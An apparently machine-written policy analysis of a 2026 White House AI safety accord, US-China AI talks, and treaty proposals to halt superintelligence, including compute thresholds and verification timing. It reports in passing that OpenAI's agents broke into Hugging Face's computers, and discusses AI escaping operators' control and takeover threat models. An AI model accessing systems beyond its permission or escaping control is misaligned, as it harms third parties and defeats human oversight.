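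The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time. For now, a company that breaks the accord mainly risks embarrassment, and perhaps a lawsuit from customers or regulators who say it misled them.

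A company has a financial reason to keep its word only if

cost of complying < chance of exposure × cost of exposure

If a proper audit would delay a product and cost a company $500 million, and a breach has a 20 percent chance of becoming public, the audit is financially worthwhile only if exposure would cost more than $2.5 billion. Some of these companies are large enough to lose that much if a scandal drives away customers. The audit is much harder to justify financially for a model that could win the race to AGI, because the cost of delay would be enormous.

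The administration has since added deadlines to the accord. According to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, the companies have agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and an independent board committee is to meet by the same date to review compliance. These dates will make it easier to see who has kept the agreement. The accord requires companies to remedy problems, but if an auditor finds that a company can't control its model, none of the accord's four layers obliges the company to stop training in the meantime.

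Several important companies did not sign the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the heads of Microsoft and AMD among those who attended the White House meeting without signing. No Chinese developer signed either. Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not say who would sit on it or how it would work.

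The executive order that Bello criticised, which Trump signed the same day, also calls for a proposed federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days. A careful definition could clear up some of the confusion, but only if it separates today's systems from ones that are vastly more capable than people.

### Trump's view of regulation

Trump has rejected international limits on AI but has said he wants some safety rules. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle superintelligence. He called the technology almost completely good, with some bad elements that people have to watch, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

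Trump sounded more flexible after meeting Xi Jinping, China's president. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that Trump announced some "joint guardrails" and said both countries wanted moderate safety regulations. But he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value, and he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins".

Trump talks like the optimistic player in the two-state game. He puts a high value on winning and seems to think a catastrophe is unlikely, so he would expect to gain by racing even if China held back. Such a player will accept safety rules that don't threaten its lead, but would agree to a halt only if it came to see the danger as greater or winning as less valuable. Trump's public remarks may not reveal what he believes, since a president who expects to negotiate has reason to sound unwilling to stop.

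The accord makes each company responsible for its own technology, and the government hasn't taken over AGI development as it would in the kind of national project Barnett and Scher described. The government does want American companies to win for the country's sake. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, says American laboratories must stay at the frontier partly because they offer the best defence against attacks that use Chinese models. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, has announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand military use of AI and drones.

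In November, Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, VOA reports. An American politician can now openly advocate a halt, but her call isn't evidence that a majority of Congress would vote for one.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024. In September 2026, during trade talks in New York, the two governments held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism. CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reports that Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the dialogue. The trade talks also covered tariffs and plans for a trade council and an investment council. China's commerce ministry said follow-up work would continue through the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first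 dialogue on AI* (2026).

Trade officials meet regularly and have their presidents' attention, so the arrangement could keep the dialogue going when other contacts fail. But it also ties the dialogue to disputes about tariffs and chips, so either government could suspend talks on loss of control over a dispute about something else, or offer safety measures in exchange for commercial concessions.

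The two governments announced a permanent dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents when Xi visited Washington later that month. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses the term "super intelligence" and China's State Council uses "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use the American term. The difference could matter if the governments ever write down a limit, because the two terms cover very different systems.

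In a November speech, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, the channel still had no public rules. Neither government had said who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

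All four groups in RAND's rogue AI exercises wanted a back channel like this one. It could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI for an attack by the other. But a government can report only what it knows, and OpenAI took about a week to understand what its agents had done to Hugging Face. A government that did know might also keep quiet, because giving an early warning would mean revealing how capable its systems were and admitting a failure, and might lead the other side to demand a halt. The channel would be more useful if the two governments agreed in advance which incidents they had to report and how quickly.

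UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had set their next meeting for 27 November and were still working out the agenda and participants. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced any results or confirmed that the meeting had taken place. They may have talked in private, but an unpublished result is of little use to other countries that want to know whether the two leaders in AI would support a limit.

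Gilad Abiri suggests in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the US and Chinese governments should discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would go further than exchanging views about risk, but AGI could escape during training, before any rule about release applied.

### China's position

Xi has been more willing than Trump to call for joint action. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, citing the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that he told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate more closely to prevent security risks from AI and always keep it under human control. China had already proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. That September, it published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, non-binding guidance that lists loss of control among the risks of advanced AI.

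Such proposals make China look responsible even if nobody accepts them. International rules would also be more useful to the country that is behind. Trump says the United States is well ahead, and a limit that applied equally to both countries would prevent it from extending its lead. China may still be sincere, since a government can fear both losing the race and losing control, and Chinese leaders have their own reason to worry about any system that the ruling party can't command.

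The best test of China's sincerity would be an act that requires sacrifice, such as letting outsiders inspect its largest data centres or delaying a model that its companies wanted to release. The United States hasn't offered inspections either, so neither country has given the other much reason to trust it.

### Human control of military AI

On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this. The Chinese foreign ministry said that AI should remain under human control but did not refer to limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Trump and Xi may therefore have expressed similar opinions without reaching an agreement.

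The arrangement between Trump and Xi would extend a November 2024 understanding in which Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch is rare and clearly defined, whereas the "major military actions" in the newer arrangement could mean anything from one missile strike to an invasion. A commander might approve each target, or approve a whole campaign once and leave the details to machines. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

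Even a precise rule would only prevent governments from deliberately letting an AI decide to attack. It would not stop an AI that has escaped its operators' control, and people may still approve whatever the machine recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions belong to people. He added that concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or worsen a war are still lacking.

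In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human judgement and accountability in the American armed forces. Congress has not passed them. If it did, they would bind the United States regardless of how China understood the conversation in Shenzhen.

### Chip controls instead of sabotage

No government is known to have attacked a rival's AI project to prevent AGI, though secret sabotage could have gone unreported. The threat of sabotage may be working as a deterrent, or governments may not yet think any project is close enough to AGI to justify an attack.

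The United States tries to slow China's progress by legal means. It restricts sales of advanced chips, and the Commerce Department has added rules against Chinese organisations renting computing power in data centres abroad. TechRadar reports that the H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip Chinese buyers can get under licence. Bessent says they have ordered few because they want to build their own chip industry, which he thinks is many years behind.

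Unlike sabotage, export controls involve no attack and are easy to relax. They might give the United States time for safety work, but only if it uses its lead for that, and Bessent talks about the lead as something to keep. The controls may also weaken a future bargain. While China depends on foreign chips, other countries can offer them as a reward for compliance or withhold them as a penalty, but neither will work once China makes enough of its own.

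If the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* is right, whether the controls help also depends on how large a gap they create, and American and Chinese officials may estimate that gap very differently.

### Other governments and the United Nations

Some Canadian legislators have called on the government to treat superintelligence as a security matter, and Canada has proposed an international testing board. Neither the call nor the proposal requires developers to do anything.

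Britain has built one of the few public bodies that can run their own tests on frontier models. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security. British law doesn't require companies to submit models for testing, so the institute still relies on their consent, and a company could refuse access even to the model that most worried officials.

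The European Union has gone furthest in law. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can impose fines and, in serious cases, ask a developer to withdraw a model from the market. But the law mainly covers models that companies offer in Europe, and it exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes. An American company could build AGI for its own research, or for the Pentagon, without putting it on the European market.

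The UN Security Council debated AI and international security in September 2025 but adopted no limits. In theory it is the body best placed to impose a global halt, because it can bind every member state. But the United States and China each have a veto, so it could act only after those two had agreed. The General Assembly, which cannot bind states in this way, has set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue on governance. The panel could give governments shared evidence about whether AI can be controlled that doesn't come from a rival or a company.

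### What a company's pause shows

OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after the network mistake of 20 September, without waiting for competitors to do the same. It also gave up the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had paid to develop. These actions disprove the strongest version of the claim, often made by opponents of a halt, that nobody can be the first to stop.

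These decisions are much weaker evidence that a company or country would halt unilaterally for a long time. Suppose a rival's AI doubles in capability, on some measure, every four months. During an 11-day halt, the rival's AI would improve by about six percent, which a leading company could easily make up. During a six-month halt, the rival's AI would become almost three times as capable. A company willing to halt for 11 days could therefore refuse to halt for six months.

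OpenAI also had a commercial reason to stop. A developer whose agents have just broken into another company's computers could face lawsuits, lost customers and new laws if it happened again. It would want to fix the fault even if it were sure of winning the race. A government considering a halt on AGI has a harder choice, because it may have to stop a system that has caused no trouble.

OpenAI itself decided when its defences were good enough to end the halt. That is a sensible standard for repairing a network, but meeting it falls well short of showing a cautious outsider that a system is controllable. If governments adopted the same standard for AGI, the developer would again be the one to decide whether its system was controllable.

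Still, the pauses give governments some useful evidence. They show that a company can switch off its most advanced work at short notice and restart it later, which makes an emergency stop look more practical. They also show that a brief stop need not ruin a company. A pause that lasted while a rival was catching up, or one that several competitors joined, would be a stronger test.

Companies might find it easier to pause together, because each could promise to stop on condition that the others did. Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" argued for slowing down. He wants the government to loosen antitrust rules, which are a real obstacle to a joint pause. Rivals that agree to delay their products together may be breaking the law, even though each is free to delay its own. Some of the companies' apparent unwillingness to stop could therefore be due to a legal barrier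 that Congress can remove.

A complete exemption from antitrust law would be risky, since companies could use safety as an excuse to divide up a market or keep out newcomers. A narrower exemption might cover only pauses that a regulator had approved, for a fixed period and with published reasons. The White House Accord contains no such exemption. Its signatories have agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards, but a voluntary accord doesn't change antitrust law.

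Other executives have warned about loss of control. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay in which he called it hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than they are. He wanted researchers to leave the "default path". Statements like this suggest that worry about control has spread to people who profit from AI, which makes it harder to dismiss as the view of outsiders, but they don't commit Meta to stopping. A promise to halt at a stated level of capability, with an outside body judging when Meta had reached it, would be much better evidence of what the company would do.

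### Public support for stopping superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported developing it. The requirement for public support makes opinion polls relevant to when a ban should end as well as whether it should begin.

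The 64 percent that Roussel and colleagues cite comes from the institute's own poll of 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025. It combines people who thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable with people who thought nobody should ever develop it. Only five percent wanted development to go as fast as possible. The margin of error for a sample that size is usually about two percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap.

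The wording of the question may explain some of the support for a halt. Few people would say they want an unsafe technology, and respondents did not have to weigh waiting against slower medical progress or a Chinese lead. Pollsters who described those drawbacks first would probably find less support.

In April and May 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology, surveyed more than 3,000 American adults. Eighty percent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. This is useful support for the institute's finding because the think tank has different aims. But rules that slow development are a much milder policy than a halt, and many respondents may have been thinking of their personal data.

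Neither poll measures how strongly people feel. Politicians know that a voter can favour a ban and still choose a candidate because of taxes or immigration, so American leaders have room to keep racing for now. But a frightening incident could make AI matter more at elections. Polls of Americans also don't measure opinion in China, whose government would have to agree to any lasting halt.

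## Proposed agreements and the terms of a halt

A treaty to halt the development of superintelligence has to specify exactly what should stop, who would check, and when work could resume. People can tell a pollster that nobody should build it yet without deciding any of these terms. Three proposals settle them in different ways.

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of MIRI. Its 15 articles would stop general-purpose AI from becoming much more capable. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty that would let large-scale development continue with outside audits and pause it only if the auditors found an unacceptable risk. Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed a framework convention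 in 2024 that would sort AI systems by risk and reserve some of the most dangerous for a joint international laboratory.

| Term | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | Cass-Beggs and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a halt | The agreement takes effect | Auditors find an unacceptable risk | Experts assess a type of AI as an unacceptable risk |
| What stops | All training above a set limit, and research towards ASI | Work on the model in question | Development of that type of AI anywhere |
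| Who joins first | The United States and China | A group that includes the United States and China | A core group, then every state |
| Who judges the evidence | The United States and China, by consensus | National AI safety institutes | A political council with scientific advisers |
| What ends the halt | No fixed test | Not stated | Adequate safety and control methods |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice and the surrender of large chip clusters | Not stated | Not stated |

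### What would trigger a halt

Under the conditional treaty, safety institutes would choose a training compute threshold. Public bodies would test any model above that threshold at intervals during development, with access to its internal workings, and private auditors would check the developer's security and management. These requirements would apply from the start, and only the pause would be conditional.

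Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but they would require a pause only if the institutes determine that it does. An AGI of unknown controllability might meet neither condition, because the institutes might be unable to show either that it was safe or that it was dangerous. The treaty would need a rule for this case. The institutes could require the developer to supply the evidence in a safety case, but the proposal leaves this optional.

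Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe four tiers of risk:

- Negligible: no common international rules
- Manageable: developers and users need a licence that meets shared standards
- Tolerable: only the joint laboratory may build and run the system
- Unacceptable: nobody may build it

They suggest setting the boundaries by comparison with other dangerous industries. Nuclear plants, for instance, must typically keep the chance of severe core damage below one in 10,000 per year. When scientists disagree about the risk of an AI system, regulators would follow the most cautious of the reasonable estimates. If estimates of the chance that an AGI escapes control ranged from one in 100,000 to one in 20, the rule would probably forbid that AGI even if most experts favoured the lower figure. Developers would therefore fight hard over which estimates counted as reasonable.

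Scher and colleagues propose a halt that would not wait for evidence that a particular system is dangerous. They argue that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and that a halt is much harder afterwards, because governments then have to control how people use the model as well as how they train new ones.

### What developers could still train

Scher and colleagues set different rules for different amounts of training compute:

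- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is forbidden.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must disclose their code and data, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.
- Models that already exist may receive up to 10²³ FLOP of further training.

These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ by mid-2025. People could keep using those models. The coalition's technical body could also exempt uses it considered safe, including safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles, sometimes above the main limit. Scher and colleagues compare this to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits below what the powers already had and required them to scrap dozens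 of warships.

Other proposals set very different compute thresholds. *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium above 10²¹ FLOP, while the campaign group PauseAI proposed regulating models above 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold 10,000 times as high. Nobody knows how much compute AGI would need, so the choice of threshold mostly reflects how much risk the drafter will accept.

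Scher and colleagues define ASI as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test whether an AI has this ability, so the agreement treats any unauthorised training beyond the limits as an attempt to build ASI. The agreement does not ban AGI by name, but its limits are meant to stop progress before an AGI could automate AI research. In effect, it would create the policy-imposed plateau that Cass-Beggs and da Mota mention in their footnotes.

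### Limits on research

A limit on compute alone would weaken as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could after three years produce a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start, and after five years one that would have taken about 2.4 × 10²⁶. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

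The agreement would therefore restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Governments would monitor some of this research and ban the rest, along with funding, teaching or publishing it. Research on a specific application, such as drug discovery, could continue if it did not advance general abilities.

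Such limits have precedents. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, and at the Asilomar conference in 1975 biologists voluntarily gave up certain genetic experiments. Restricting AI research would be harder, because millions of people know the basic methods and companies profit from improving them.

Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea and admit that governments could abuse the power to monitor researchers. They argue that the current path is worse because it may leave one to ten people in control of an ASI. This argument is weaker if ASI is still far away, since the monitoring would start immediately.

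### Who would be in charge

Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China control of the agreement through an Executive Council, which could add members later. The council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. Other governments could suggest amendments but not vote on them. This arrangement reflects where the leading developers are. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

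The veto would stop either country from relaxing the limits alone, but it would also make them hard to tighten. If training methods improved despite the restrictions on research, a limit that stayed at 10²⁴ FLOP would allow stronger AI every year. The head of the technical body could lower the limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it.

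Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would need a special arrangement because of its disputed status. It already accepts international nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues want a globally representative process for deciding on risks to all of humanity. A scientific commission would estimate the risks, and a political council would decide which to tolerate. This process would give smaller countries more influence, but agreement might take longer.

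A framework convention is meant to reduce that delay by letting governments agree on general aims and procedures first, then add detailed obligations in separate protocols. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, argue that this may be the most workable form for an AI treaty if it combines a wide scope with specific obligations where states already agree. Where states disagree, the process can be very slow. Governments adopted the United Nations climate convention in 1992, but the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits on emissions, did not take effect until 2005. For this reason, Cass-Beggs and colleagues would make a protocol on AI safety an early priority.

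The conditional treaty relies on national safety institutes, and Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to do the most sensitive tests only on models built in its own country. Other countries would have to trust its results. If an American institute declared an American AGI controllable, China would have good reason to want its own experts to see the evidence, and the AGI would not be known to be controllable until those experts were satisfied.

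### A joint laboratory

Cass-Beggs and colleagues would let a joint international laboratory build AI systems that are too risky for companies or individual states to develop. With no competitors, the laboratory would have less reason to neglect safety. It could study stronger AI during a halt and share the benefits of that research.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues say that if AI advances quickly but nobody can reliably control it, even the joint laboratory should hold back from training the most powerful models possible. This might rule out building an AGI there if nobody knew whether it could be controlled.

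Earlier proposals set compute limits for international laboratories. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues review, would allow only a joint laboratory to train models using between 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and would prohibit anything larger. Scholefield and colleagues' own treaty would not exempt an international laboratory.

There are reasonable arguments for and against letting an international laboratory develop stronger models during a halt. Scientists may need such models to learn how to control them, but an AGI that can escape from a company can also escape from an international laboratory. The laboratory would also train staff from many countries, who could go home knowing how to build its models, so a government that left the agreement would need less time to develop AGI by itself.

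### How a halt would end

The articles that Scher and colleagues drafted contain no test for lifting the halt. The agreement has no expiry date, and the Executive Council would review it every three years. In their explanation, the drafters suggest some conditions:

- researchers have solved alignment problems successfully for years
- experts agree that methods for aligning ASI work
- strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous AI
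- a globally monitored project can continue development with due caution

Governments might also want to deal first with unemployment and the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues expect that all this could take decades. They accept that a five-year halt might reduce the danger substantially but think it could be too short.

Leaving out a test may make the agreement easier to sign, but it postpones the hardest argument. The United States and China would both have to agree that the conditions had been met, so either could prolong the halt for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preventing the other from regaining its lead. Adding members to the council would make a prolonged halt more likely. If each member had an independent 50 percent chance of accepting the evidence at a given review, a council of two would accept it unanimously 25 percent of the time, and a council of five about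 3 percent.

The framework convention would bar anyone from building AI of unacceptable risk until adequate safety and control mechanisms were available to reduce the risk to a tolerable level. But Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled how much assurance to require, who would measure it, or whether anyone can obtain it for an unprecedented technology.

### Withdrawal

A country could leave the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it could still face "Protective Actions" if there was credible evidence that it was trying to build ASI. These actions range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres.

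A government that left the agreement to build AGI would have little reason to hand over its chips first. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, despite years of pressure. The clause therefore depends on a threat of force, as MAIM does. The agreement improves on MAIM because it defines in advance which activities are forbidden, but it carries the same risk of war.

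Scher and colleagues mention ways to make force less necessary. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chip clusters, or make new chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Governments could also put important data centres in third countries. These measures would make withdrawing from an agreement much less useful, but each country would have to trust that the other could not shut down its economy's computers by mistake or as blackmail.

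### Whether developers should have to prove control first

The case for a long halt depends on the argument that nobody should build AGI until they have shown that they can control it. Supporters reason that an uncontrollable AGI could do irreversible harm, that its developer might not recognise the danger in time, and that waiting keeps the option of building it later.

Regulators of other dangerous technologies often put the burden of proof on the developer. Miotti and Wasil want AI companies to bear the same burden by providing "affirmative evidence of safety", according to Scholefield and colleagues. Ideally a company would show that it understood how its system reached conclusions, but Miotti and Wasil admit that no company can do so now. Luca Righetti, by contrast, expects governments will have to prove danger. He wants tests whose results would persuade the public, such as a controlled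 trial of whether AI helps non-experts make biological weapons.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is mixed. Suppose officials are 80 percent confident that an AGI is controllable, but require 99 percent confidence as proof. The AGI is forbidden if the developer must prove that it is controllable, but development continues if the government must prove that it is dangerous.

The argument is easier to judge if the cost of waiting is part of it. Let *T* be the length of a halt in years, *L* the loss from a catastrophe, measured in years of the benefits AGI would bring, and *r* the amount by which the halt reduces the chance of catastrophe. The halt is worthwhile if

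*r* × *L* > *T*

If *L* is 1,000 years, a 20-year halt is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than two percentage points. But the value of a temporary halt depends on the research done during it, because *r* would be close to zero if nobody learned how to control AGI in the meantime.

### The proof may never come

Critics can argue that no developer will ever meet the burden. The UK AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. If Yampolskiy is right, a halt on ASI would be permanent.

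Supporters can reply that the standard need not require certainty, since regulators allow nuclear plants that have a small chance of disaster. However, engineers can estimate that chance partly from how often pumps and valves have failed, and there is no such record for AGI. Supporters can also argue that if nobody can even estimate the chance of an irreversible catastrophe, that is a reason not to risk one. This argument is persuasive for ASI, but less so for a few copies of a human-level AGI in a guarded facility. An agreement could set a lower standard for AGI than for ASI, as long as inspectors could prevent the step from AGI to ASI.

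### A halt may stop the research it needs

One objection to a halt is that researchers might need more capable models to learn how to control them. The new kinds of failure that OpenAI found in its long-task model support this objection. Some safety methods also make AI more useful. For instance, training language models on human ratings of their answers began partly as safety research and helped make chatbots commercially successful. A ban on better training methods might prevent similar work.

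Scher and colleagues would let people keep studying existing models, and the technical body could approve larger runs for safety evaluations. There is plenty to study, since researchers still cannot explain much of what current models do. They also reject the plan to build an early AGI and have it solve alignment. It might be too weak to do this or might not be controllable itself, and making it stronger would increase the danger.

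Those answers work well for the first years of a halt. Later, once researchers had learned most of what they could from existing models, the case for a closely guarded laboratory would become stronger. Governments would also have to fund much of the safety research, because companies would have less reason to pay for work on models they were not allowed to build.

### A restart could be abrupt

If the world kept making chips and improving its methods during a halt, developers could build far stronger AI as soon as the halt ended. If the stock of chips grew by 30 percent a year for ten years, it would end up about 14 times as large. If methods also improved threefold each year, each calculation would achieve as much as about 59,000 did before the halt. If progress in methods were held to 20 percent a year, each calculation would achieve only as much as about six did before.

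In this example, better methods make a restart far more dangerous than extra chips do, which supports the unpopular limits on research. Scher and colleagues would also let the Executive Council cap annual chip production, mainly so that a country leaving the agreement could not build ASI quickly. They considered destroying existing chips, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but decided against it because people would lose the AI services they already use.

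Governments could also end a halt gradually. If they tripled the compute limit every two years, provided nothing had gone wrong, the limit would take about 13 years to rise from 10²⁴ to above 10²⁷ FLOP. Small steps would give researchers time to study each new level, but a single increase could still allow a system that people could not control.

### One power may gain by staying out

A country that refused to sign could keep working on AI while its rivals stopped. Scher and colleagues propose denying AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement, while members could keep using chips under supervision. If that failed, members could turn to sanctions and eventually force. Scholefield and colleagues describe a jurisdictional certification scheme, proposed by Robert Trager and colleagues, in which countries that met international standards would instead restrict trade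 in AI products with those that did not.

Most countries depend on foreign chips, so these measures could make staying out unattractive. They would have much less effect on the United States or China. If either refused to join, the other would probably see little reason to stop, so a global halt would not be realistic. A halt by the leader alone could at best buy time for the negotiations that Barnett and Scher suggested.

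### The Baruch Plan and the order of concessions

Even if both powers wanted a halt, they would have to agree on who gives up what before the controls exist. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the American representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mines onwards. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls were working. Five days later, the Soviet representative Andrei Gromyko proposed that governments first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, and then work out the controls.

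Each proposal put most of the early risk on the other country. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory to inspectors and give up its own bomb project while the United States kept its monopoly for an unknown time. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would destroy their bombs before they could check whether the Soviet Union was building any, which it was already trying to do. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. A better order of steps might not have saved the plan, because Stalin badly wanted the bomb, but the dispute over that order made it easy for each side to refuse.

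A halt on AGI would be easier in one way, because nobody would have to surrender an AGI they already owned. But the United States would give up its chance to extend its lead, as Scher and colleagues admit, and China would have to reveal more about its data centres, so each might want the other to go first.

Scher and colleagues describe one possible sequence, in which the United States and China would begin with joint declarations, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. They would then share confidential information each year and announce large training runs in advance. Next, they would negotiate limits and test ways to check them before the halt began. The AI dialogue and incident channel agreed in 2026 would fit early in this sequence.

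Small matched steps limit what either side can lose. If a country divides a concession into ten equal steps and stops as soon as its rival cheats, it loses at most about a tenth of the concession's value. But if each step takes six months, the process takes five years, and AGI could arrive before it ends. Scher and colleagues would give countries only 120 days after the agreement takes force to declare and gather their large chip clusters. They also consider starting with the biggest data centres, though this would take longer and give cheats more time to hide chips.

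Baruch also wanted to prevent any country from using its veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules, but the Soviet Union would not accept this. Scher and colleagues would let the United States and China keep a veto. That makes it easier for both to join, but the council could not punish either country without that country's consent, and these are the two countries most able to build AGI. Each would have to rely on its own ability to detect cheating by the other and respond in time.

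## How compliance could be checked

A country that signs a halt needs to know that its rivals have stopped too, early enough to act if they haven't. Governments may refuse to sign an agreement they cannot check, as *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points out. How early they need to know depends on the breakout time, which is how long a country that breaks the agreement needs to reach the forbidden capability. Checking protects the other members only if

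time to detect + time to decide + time to act < breakout time

Suppose inspectors have a ten percent chance each month of finding a secret project, and governments then need six months to stop it. With a breakout time of 12 months, inspectors have to find the project in the first six, and they have about a 47 percent chance of doing so. Doubling their monthly chance would raise that to 74 percent, while doubling the breakout time would raise it to 85 percent. Limits that slow a cheat down can therefore help more than better inspectors.

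*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, gives a country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. If the Executive Council calls for an inspection, the country must open the suspected site within 24 hours. These deadlines are very short for diplomacy, but a large data centre could finish a forbidden training run before they expire.

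### How long a forbidden training run takes

Drafters usually count AI chips in units of Nvidia's H100. If an H100 performs an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training, one chip would need about 79 years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the total above which the draft forbids training. Sixteen chips, the most the draft lets an owner keep together without registering them, would need about five years, and 1,000 chips about a month.

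Better training methods shorten these times. The table also shows how long the same chips would need, after three years of progress, to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today.

| Chips | Today | After three years of threefold annual progress | After three years of sixfold annual progress | When the draft's authors expect to have registered larger clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
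| 16 | 5 years | 67 days | 8 days | Year 2 |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 11 days | 32 hours | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 26 hours | 3 hours | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 2.6 hours | 19 minutes | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 15 minutes | 2 minutes | Day 1 |

Scher and colleagues allow for less precise arithmetic and busier chips, so they assume that chips run about 2.5 times as fast as this. By their figures, 1,000 chips need 12 days to finish a forbidden run, 100 chips need 117 days and 16 chips need two years. Their registration dates therefore fall at or just before the time a cluster could finish such a run. The treaty's 120-day deadline for declaring clusters is stricter, although the appendix expects the smallest clusters to take two years.

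No complaint procedure could stop a violation that a data centre with 100,000 chips can complete in hours. Inspectors would already have to be on site, or the chips would have to be switched off.

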